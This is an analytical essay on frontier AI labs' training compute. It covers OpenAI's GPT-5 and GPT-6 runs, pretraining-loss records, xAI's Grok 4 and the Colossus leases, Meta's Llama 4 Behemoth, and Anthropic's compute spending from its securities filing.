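The comparison depends partly on what counts as training GPT-5. A lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's training compute should then count towards the smaller model's total. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way and all of its compute counted, GPT-5's total would by definition be higher than GPT-4.5's. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this.

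### Other reasons to train a smaller flagship

Perhaps more pretraining was no longer worth the money. GPT-4.5 used around ten times GPT-4's compute, and a reasoning model built on the much smaller GPT-4o soon beat it at the work customers paid for, such as coding. *GPT 4.5* calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", but this explanation doesn't require the scaling laws to fail. They predict how a model's error at guessing the next token falls as compute grows, and the error could keep falling as predicted while each further drop made less difference to users. In that case, OpenAI would have kept the pretraining run small even if RL experiments had needed no compute.

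A shortage of data could have had the same effect. A bigger pretraining run needs more good text or has to reuse the same text. RL needs tasks that a scorer can mark reliably and that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. As the model improves, more of its tasks become too easy, and extra chips can't make up for that. Epoch AI thinks the supply of RL tasks probably limits how fast post-training can grow, and it lists shortages of pretraining text and RL tasks as reasons its forecast for GPT-6 might be wrong.

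Another factor is the cost of serving the model, which OpenAI made available to all users, including those who pay nothing (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). A large reasoning model is expensive to serve because each token costs more and the model writes many of them before it answers. At GPT-4.5's list price, an answer with 2,000 output tokens costs 30 cents. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, even a fraction of that would have been a strong reason to keep the flagship small, regardless of how much pretraining could still improve it.

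Epoch AI objects to the serving-cost explanation on the grounds that OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. OpenAI's "mini" models suggest that this works fairly well. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual recall. But the objection holds only if OpenAI had time to train the large model first, so serving costs and time pressure together could explain more than either alone.

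Records inside OpenAI could separate these explanations:

- If pretraining had weakened, the same RL recipe would have gained little more on GPT-4.5 than on a smaller model.
- If the tests were the problem, RL would have worked well on GPT-4.5 in the few trials OpenAI could afford.
- If tasks were scarce, progress would have levelled off as the model used them up, and picked up again when new ones arrived.
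- If serving costs decided the matter, OpenAI would have had a better large model that it chose not to sell widely.

OpenAI has published none of this. Its choices in 2026 are indirect evidence of why it trained GPT-5 on less compute, because by then it had far more chips. Those chips would allow larger models again if OpenAI had been trying to save compute on tests or serving, but not if the returns to pretraining were exhausted.

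### How large RL has become

The clearest published figures on the growth of post-training come from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that reports more about its training than the leading American companies do. For its V3 model of December 2024, it reported about 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining and only 5,000 of post-training. A month later, DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 on V3, using another 147,000 GPU-hours. That figure includes a preliminary version trained by RL alone. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek said its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost.

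| Model | Released | Post-training relative to pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% |

The share rose at least fiftyfold in a year, with most of the rise in the first month. The V3.2 figure is a lower bound, and it is a share of cost. Because RL runs at low utilisation, RL's share of the computation could be much smaller.

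Evidence about the American labs is weaker. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, includes an outside guess that RL used almost as much compute as pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. Before GPT-5 came out, the AI Futures Project estimated that the best share for post-training was anywhere from 20% to 90%, and thought the companies themselves probably weren't sure. If GPT-5's post-training used nearly as much compute as its pretraining, it was far larger than in Epoch AI's illustration, and GPT-5's total could stay below GPT-4.5's only because its pretraining run was less than half as large.

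Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further also adds much more to the total. Tripling post-training adds 2% to total training compute when it is 1% of the total, but doubles the total when it is half. Post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining and grows tenfold every four months matches pretraining in eight months and is ten times as large four months later. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this pace couldn't last much more than a year, and that further gains would then require larger training runs overall. It therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

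### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), because he wants labs to compare such figures when they set shared safety standards. The measurements use a fixed set of OpenAI's own code held out of training.

The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token, averaged across tokens, so lower is better. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 lists four of the values in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The last column below converts each value into the typical probability (a geometric mean) of the correct token.

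| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 is the exception, with about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. GPT-4.5 was therefore OpenAI's best-pretrained model in early 2025, and the flagships that followed it that year, including GPT-5, had weaker pretraining.

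Capability kept rising while pretraining stood still, which is the best support so far for Epoch AI's account. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December. GPT-4.5's extra compute did lower its loss, which counts against the idea that pretraining had stopped working, at least in the narrow sense. The stronger version of the argument was that the improvement wasn't worth the money to OpenAI's customers, and that can't be judged from this record.

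Pretraining then improved quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the internal model. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Between February and November, it fell by about 0.12, more than in the previous three years together.

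Some of the pattern may come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the values may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate the progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole curve's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the held-out data set is small. Release dates also distort the pattern, since a lab may hold a finished model for months or release several in quick succession.

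### Larger runs or better methods

Loss can fall because a training run used more compute or because it used better methods. Neither the record nor METR's fit of it shows which, because the chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would largely settle the question, because models trained with the same methods would lie along one smooth curve and a model trained with better methods would fall below it.

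Rough arithmetic shows that either cause could be large enough. In the 2020 scaling-law experiments behind the 6-FLOP rule, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. With that exponent, reducing loss from GPT-4's 0.913 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes about 38 times the compute, or 8 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI could carry out a run of that size in 2026. The exponent comes from much smaller models trained on web text, so the true multiple for code could be very different.

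Better methods could have done as much. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by 12 times, and better model recipes reduced it by 3.7 times. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 44 times in six years. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 20 million times less than GPT-4.5, and the gains may not carry over to a flagship. Labs also need experiments to improve data and recipes, so a lab that progresses this way will use a lot of compute on experiments and a modest amount on the final run.

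According to 自由時報, Pachocki attributed OpenAI's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing resources, and to a lesser extent to AI that automates research. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, the user gw (2026) gives a more detailed explanation in reply to METR. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied the accumulated research and used chips it already had for a few successively larger runs. Five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for a training run of three to four months, the length outsiders usually assume.

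gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to know that it is true. It fits the timing well, since OpenAI's fleet had grown 17-fold in two years while its pretraining had hardly moved. It also adds a possible reason for GPT-5's size that Epoch AI doesn't consider: OpenAI may have tried to pretrain a larger model and failed. GPT-4.5 shows that the company could complete a large run in 2024, so any failure must have come in the attempts to go beyond it or to build on it.

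The loss record leaves out RL altogether. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic. A lab could double its training compute by adding RL without changing its pretraining loss.

### Whether GPT-6 was larger

Epoch AI's forecast has probably come true, though the evidence is a chip count rather than an estimate of FLOP. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), from the Chinese gaming site 3DM, relays an interview in which Brockman said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, its first training cluster of that size. Each chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they equal about 250,000 H100s, four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

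Brockman's remark, as 3DM reports it, doesn't include the length of the run. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would match GPT-4.5's 2 × 10^26 FLOP in about a month and reach almost 6 × 10^26 in three months, slightly more than Grok 4. If most of the time went to RL at 10% utilisation, three months would only just match GPT-4.5. GPT-6 could therefore have used less compute than its predecessor only if the run was short or very inefficient, or if OpenAI used the full cluster for only part of it. The much lower loss of GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests a larger run, though better methods could have produced the same drop.

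OpenAI's return to stronger pretraining supports the view that shortages of compute and time limited GPT-5's size. A lab that believed pretraining could no longer improve its models would not have gone back to it as soon as it had the chips. It is still unclear whether experiments or serving customers contributed more to the compute shortage in 2025, because the new chips provided more compute for both.

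### OpenAI's compute in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending approximately $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. The 2025 budget would therefore be close to $17 billion, with a little over $8 billion each for R&D and inference. The R&D amount is near the $9 billion that OpenAI had projected. Inference spending grew much faster than R&D spending, to about four times Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of $2 billion, or a little over twice the higher figure in the leaked Azure bills.

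By a rough estimate, serving customers explains only part of why GPT-5's final training run was so small. GPT-4.5 cost about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If R&D had kept its 74% share of total compute spending in 2025 and the flagship had kept its 8% of R&D, GPT-5's final run would have cost almost $1 billion. The shift towards inference reduces that to about $670 million, which is still more than GPT-4.5's $400 million. But GPT-5 probably cost less than GPT-4.5, so the flagship's share of R&D must have fallen as well, to under 5%.

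The split for 2026 isn't known. If it stayed even, OpenAI would have about $25 billion for R&D compute, five times as much as in 2024. A GPT-6 run on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would occupy about a seventh of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Over three months, the run would use less than 4% of that fleet's annual capacity, or about 7% of the half devoted to R&D. Both shares would be smaller if chips added during the year were counted. OpenAI could therefore train a flagship with several times GPT-5's compute and still use more than nine-tenths of its R&D compute for other work.

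## xAI and Meta: two labs that made the flagship run larger

In July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released Grok 4, which was trained on more compute than GPT-5 even though xAI had far fewer chips than OpenAI. A larger run was therefore possible in 2025, and it was at least partly by choice that OpenAI didn't release one. Meta also trained a model, Llama 4 Behemoth, that was bigger than its previous flagship, but the increase was much smaller than xAI's and Meta never released the model.

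### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI trained both Grok models on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In September 2024, Musk announced that its first 100,000 H100s were running, 122 days after work began, and that the cluster would double within months (Fortune (2024) quotes the post). Some of the new chips were H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same peak arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. By xAI's account, the cluster passed 200,000 chips in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

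Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. R&D World gives a reported figure of around 200 million GPU-hours, which would have kept the first 100,000 chips busy for 83 days. At 40% utilisation, that is just under 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

For Grok 4, xAI kept pretraining compute at Grok 3's level and scaled up reinforcement learning (RL). The company's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL on the 200,000-chip cluster "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of earlier RL. xAI also expanded its set of automatically checkable tasks well beyond maths and coding, and credits new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in efficiency.

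Musk said that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation (R&D World). The increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 makes sense only if he meant reinforcement learning rather than all of the training. Ten times Grok 3's reported chip time is 2 billion GPU-hours, which would take 200,000 chips almost 14 months, and Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3.

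Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost once from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, and again by adding the chips' depreciation during the run to the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The two results agree, but both depend on the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It also warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

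The published figures are hard to reconcile. If pretraining took 200 million GPU-hours, Epoch AI's total leaves only 46 million for RL, well short of "pretraining scale". If xAI meant that RL and pretraining took equal chip time, the total is 400 million hours and the cost is about $800 million.

Reaching Epoch AI's separate estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours would require the chips to run at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is high even for pretraining and much higher than RL usually achieves. With 8-bit numbers, 29% of peak speed would be enough. Alternatively, 200 million hours of pretraining at 40% utilisation and 200 million of RL at 10% would total about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

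All these totals are above the 2 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for GPT-4.5, so Grok 4 was probably the larger run, though it is less clear by how much. The usual estimates make it two and a half times the size of GPT-4.5 in FLOP, but it was only a third larger in chip-hours.

### Grok 4's share of xAI's chips

The share depends heavily on which months are counted, because some or all of the pretraining may have happened in late 2024, when xAI had half as many chips. The table shows the run's chip-hours as a share of those available, using both Epoch AI's figure of 246 million for the run and the higher figure of 400 million.

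| Chips counted | H100-hours available | Share at 246 million | Share at 400 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus from September 2024 to Grok 4's release, doubling in January | 1.2 billion | 21% | 33% |
| The same, doubling in May | 0.9 billion | 27% | 44% |
| All xAI's chips in 2025, growing smoothly from 203,000 to 615,000 H100-equivalents | 3.3 billion | 8% | 12% |

The calendar year is the easiest period to compare with other labs. GPT-4.5 used 185 million chip-hours, about 10% of what OpenAI's fleet could supply in 2024, so xAI's allocation was not extreme by 2024 standards. But OpenAI's fleet could supply about 7.9 billion chip-hours in 2025, so GPT-5's share was at most about 2% if it used no more chip time than GPT-4.5.

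If OpenAI had also given its flagship 8% of its compute in 2025, the run would have had about 600 million H100-hours. At 30% utilisation, that is roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the training compute of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had enough chips for such a run, although it may have lacked the time or a training recipe that worked at that size.

xAI also had fewer customers to serve. About 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features in March 2026, according to the original stock-market filing by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI in February 2026. OpenAI had around a billion users.

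### What SpaceX's accounts show

SpaceX reports xAI's finances as part of an AI segment that also includes the social network X. These figures are in billions of dollars. The capital spending figures come from the original filing, and the rest come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| AI segment | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
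| Revenue | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of revenue | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Research and development | 1.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Capital spending | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |

The R&D expense includes salaries, but SpaceX breaks down the 2025 increase in enough detail to estimate a range for compute costs. Of the $3.9 billion increase, $1.67 billion came from chip depreciation, $1.44 billion from infrastructure and cloud computing, and $775 million from staff and overheads. R&D compute therefore cost at least $3.1 billion in 2025, and at most about $4.3 billion, because staff and overheads cost at least the $775 million by which they grew.

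Grok 4's training run would be 11–16% of that R&D compute spending if it cost $490 million, or 19–26% if it cost $800 million. Both ranges are probably too high because they count the whole cost of the run in 2025. So xAI, the lab with the largest known training run, appears to have spent at least three-quarters of its R&D compute on other things, including any chips that were idle or still being set up. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

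The $2.2 billion cost of revenue includes hosting X, payments to people who post there and other expenses, so serving Grok cost less than that. R&D spending was more than twice the cost of revenue. This is consistent with a lab that had enough chips for a large training run because few customers needed them.

### Leasing Colossus to Anthropic

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in the first two months. After three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, almost five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4 is equal to about twelve days of rent at that rate.

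The lease covers all of Colossus 1, the original site, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at around 300,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s there, which would leave about 95,000 of the leased chips at Colossus 2. If each of those is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Anthropic is renting about 540,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as xAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

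xAI still had chips of its own, because Colossus 2 was growing quickly. Epoch AI reported a target of around 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the site, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 there when it filed. Both versions of the filing assert that the company has enough capacity for its own models. The May version describes the lease as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", but the June amendment drops the word "unused".

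A less flattering explanation is that xAI had trouble using Colossus 1, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Data took too long to travel between the site and two other campuses more than ten miles away, the network equipment was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of chips. In a run that uses the whole cluster, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at each step.

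These faults explain why xAI would train Grok 5 elsewhere, but not why it gave up the chips altogether, because small experiments and customer requests can run on a single server or a group of identical ones. A lab with a long queue of experiments could have kept Colossus 1 for those and used Colossus 2 for the large run.

xAI may have been short of people to design the experiments. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), its pretraining team shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to May 2026, and staff accidentally deleted important training data. SpaceX also had financial reasons to take the deal. Its AI segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

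The lease implies that xAI expected to gain less from using the chips than the $15 billion a year Anthropic would pay. The chips could still have been valuable to xAI, because the rent is high. It works out to about $3.20 per H100-equivalent hour, well above the roughly $2 that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. Musk has called the arrangement short-term, and SpaceX could take the chips back after giving notice.

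But SpaceX then leased out more compute. Huxiu reports that Google will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month. Together the three leases are worth almost $28 billion a year at full rates, more than five times what the AI segment spent on R&D in 2025.

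### Meta's Llama models

Meta has disclosed more about its training runs than xAI has. Its model card for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, lists 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, and 39.3 million for all three versions combined. Earlier that year, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would have 350,000 H100s by December, or almost 600,000 H100-equivalents including its other chips. The 350,000 H100s alone could have supplied the largest version's 30.8 million hours in less than four days.

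The Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, took even less compute. Their model card lists 7.4 million GPU-hours for the two together, which is under a fifth of the Llama 3.1 total and less than a day on 350,000 H100s. Each model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training. Meta also trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Behemoth, which it was training at the same time.

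Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token, and Meta said its training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates more than three times GPT-4's compute, or over 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Behemoth used only around one and a half times as much compute as its predecessor and about an eighth as much as Grok 4.

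Meta reported that each of Behemoth's 32,000 chips ran at 390 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the run would take between 37 million and 43 million GPU-hours, or seven to eight weeks. It would cost $80 million to $90 million at the price assumed for GPT-4.5.

The 32,000 chips were about 13% of the 248,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2024. The run equaled less than 1% of the chip time available to the lab in 2025, when its fleet roughly quadrupled. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to have limited Behemoth's size.

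Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 while it was still in training, and reported that it beat GPT-4.5 and other rivals on several maths and science benchmarks. Epoch AI judges that it didn't clearly outperform the best competing models. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. With Behemoth unreleased, only Scout and Maverick count as final runs for Llama 4, so Meta's final runs shrank by four-fifths from one generation to the next.

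### How Meta divides its chips

Meta's chips also run the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and these bring in most of its revenue. Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that frontier AI and recommendation each had roughly half of the company's AI chips in mid-2025. The two uses partly overlap, because the recommendation systems are also large transformers and research on one can help the other.

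At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, though some were probably not yet installed. Epoch AI's median estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that now develops Meta's flagship models, is 43% of that total. The 90% range is 26% to 71%, so the division may have had more or less compute than the rest of Meta.

The lab's share has probably grown since mid-2025. Zuckerberg promised its researchers "industry-leading levels of compute" when he recruited them, and from late 2025 Meta signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. As those contracts take effect, Meta will use much more compute than it owns, and the lab can expand without taking chips from advertising. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that Meta was spending heavily to catch up with the leading labs, but gave no figure for how it was dividing its chips that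 year.

### What the larger runs bought

Grok 4 was a very strong model when it came out. xAI reported a score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, nearly double the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A version that runs several agents in parallel was the first model to reach 50% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. The lead ended in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI called GPT-5 the new state of the art, although OpenAI had probably trained it on less than half of Grok 4's compute.

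That comparison doesn't show that Grok 4's extra compute was wasted, because the two labs used different data and methods. xAI also made several changes at once between Grok 3 and Grok 4, using far more RL, a wider range of tasks, more efficient training and practice in using tools. If the sixfold efficiency gain is real, it was worth as much as six times the chips. xAI published a curve of scores on Humanity's Last Exam rising smoothly with training compute, which is some evidence that the extra RL helped, but only on one benchmark.

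Behemoth is even weaker evidence about returns to scale. With the exponent from the 2020 scaling laws, one and a half times the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 2%. Differences in data or architecture could easily hide an improvement that small, and Meta changed both between Llama 3 and Llama 4. Behemoth's main disadvantage may have been that Meta put its compute into pretraining just as rivals were getting large gains from RL. If so, Behemoth was a poor use of compute in 2025, but a larger run using the newer methods might not disappoint.

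The number of researchers may explain more of xAI's choice than the returns do. If its pretraining team had about 20 people in mid-2025, Colossus had 10,000 chips for each of them. A small team can test only so many ideas at once, so a lab with many chips and few researchers delays less research when it commits a large share of its chips to one run. OpenAI probably had many more experiments waiting for chips, so the same run would have delayed more of its research.

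xAI also still depended on its competitors despite having the largest run. Huxiu reports that xAI spent months training its coding model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, and that its engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary after Anthropic cut off access.

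## Anthropic in 2026: a securities filing and a one-week measurement

Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, had much more use for chips in 2026 than xAI did. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Most of that went to R&D, even though revenue was 14 times higher than a year earlier. These figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October in preparation for selling shares. A prospectus is better evidence than the leaks behind the OpenAI estimates, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But the split between research and customers is an estimate that depends on how the two are defined.

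### One expense line for all compute

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense, while SpaceX splits its compute between cost of revenue and R&D. Anthropic's compute costs include training new models as well as answering customers' requests (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

The half-year figures below are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the figures for the second and third quarters of 2026. The first-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus those for the second quarter. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

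| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute relative to revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 201% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

The $9.9 billion paid for research and training as well as serving customers, so Anthropic spent less on serving customers than the 58% of third-quarter revenue shown in the last column.

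Compute spending grew 77% between the second and third quarters, while revenue grew 47%. Some of the extra spending went on higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50% (an invented figure) and the company bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, the quantity of compute grew by only 48%. The Colossus lease alone would cost $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, though Anthropic may not class it as short-term.

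### What "less than a third" may leave out

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing attributes most of the first-half compute bill to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third to serving Claude's customers. The estimate is probably Anthropic's own, since only the company has records of which jobs ran on which chips. By that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3 billion, and R&D cost at least $6 billion if it accounted for everything else.

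The other two-thirds of the bill may not all be R&D. People who use Claude without paying are arguably not customers, so Anthropic may have counted the cost of answering them with R&D. It may have done the same with the cost of running Claude for its own engineers. If uses like these made up 10% of the total bill and Anthropic counted them with R&D, then R&D in the narrower sense was about 57% of the bill.

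Idle chips raise the same problem. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its commitments to cloud companies remain. If Anthropic measures customer use and counts the rest as research, idle time makes R&D look larger. If it divides idle time in proportion to use, the split between research and customer use doesn't change.

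The $8.9 billion includes almost none of Anthropic's commitments for capacity that suppliers haven't yet delivered, because capacity isn't an expense until Anthropic can use it. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) described a draft of the filing in September. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

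Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to their models through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic's serving costs cover these sales more completely. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the compute and gives the provider a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI's compute bill left out this inference, and the company booked only 20% of the revenue. The share for Anthropic's customers is therefore low even though it includes inference that OpenAI's method would have left out.

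### The split in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how Anthropic divided its compute spending in 2025 from reports in The Information. Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI took to be all of its R&D compute. The company also expected $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40%, so delivering its products would cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated all of that cost as inference, which makes R&D 60% of the $6.8 billion total.

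The filing supports the total. If quarterly spending grew at a constant rate from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.6 billion on compute in 2025. Subtracting the $4.1 billion for training leaves $2.5 billion for inference and everything else, close to the figure from the gross margin.

Epoch AI's figure for total expenses was much too low, though. It got $9.7 billion by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. Almazora reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which, with actual revenue of $4.6 billion, puts expenses above $12.6 billion. The projected loss was an EBITDA figure, which leaves out depreciation, and companies often exclude stock-based pay from such figures too. Since the compute total agrees closely with the filing, most of the missing $3 billion was probably for something other than compute.

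The weakest part of the 2025 estimate is deriving inference spending from gross margin, because the cost of delivering a product can also include customer support, payment fees and perhaps the revenue share that Anthropic gives cloud providers. If a sixth of the $2.7 billion went to such expenses, inference cost about $2.3 billion, and R&D's share of compute in 2025 was already close to two-thirds.

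### Whether customers crowded out research

R&D's share at Anthropic appears to have risen from 60% in 2025 to more than two-thirds in the first half of 2026, while annualized revenue was running at seven times the 2025 level. At OpenAI, R&D's share of compute spending fell from nearly three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

It is more certain that R&D's share of compute spending didn't fall than that it rose. A small change in how free users or cloud fees are treated would remove the rise, which also depends on the periods compared. If the 40% gross margin applied throughout 2025, serving customers took about 30% of compute spending in the first half of that year and nearly half in the second. R&D's share would then have dropped from 70% to a little over 50% before returning to above two-thirds in the first half of 2026. It would have hardly changed from a year earlier, while revenue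 grew 14-fold.

The rule that more customers mean a smaller share of compute for research doesn't fit Anthropic in this period, because revenue is a poor measure of the chips that customers use. In 2025, by Epoch AI's method, Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent at most 18 cents. If the figure had stayed at 60 cents, inference would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill.

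Anthropic could have lowered its cost per dollar of revenue by charging more, serving each request with less computation, or keeping its inference chips busier. Part of the improvement may come from comparing a gross margin, which includes costs other than compute, with an estimate of compute alone. That difference is unlikely to explain all of it, because even if only $2 billion of the 2025 figure was compute, the cost per dollar of revenue still fell by more than half.

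Customers also paid for the research. Lorica notes that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter the company made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for all its training. A lab in this position can buy more chips for research because it has more customers, as long as suppliers have chips to sell.

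The premium Anthropic paid in the third quarter suggests that it couldn't get enough capacity under its cheaper contracts, so customers and researchers may have competed for chips. But some of the inference capacity may never have been available for research, because Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control the chips its cloud partners use to serve its models.

Anthropic also had a strategic reason to give researchers chips that it could have used to serve more customers. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve its successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

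### Spending since 2023

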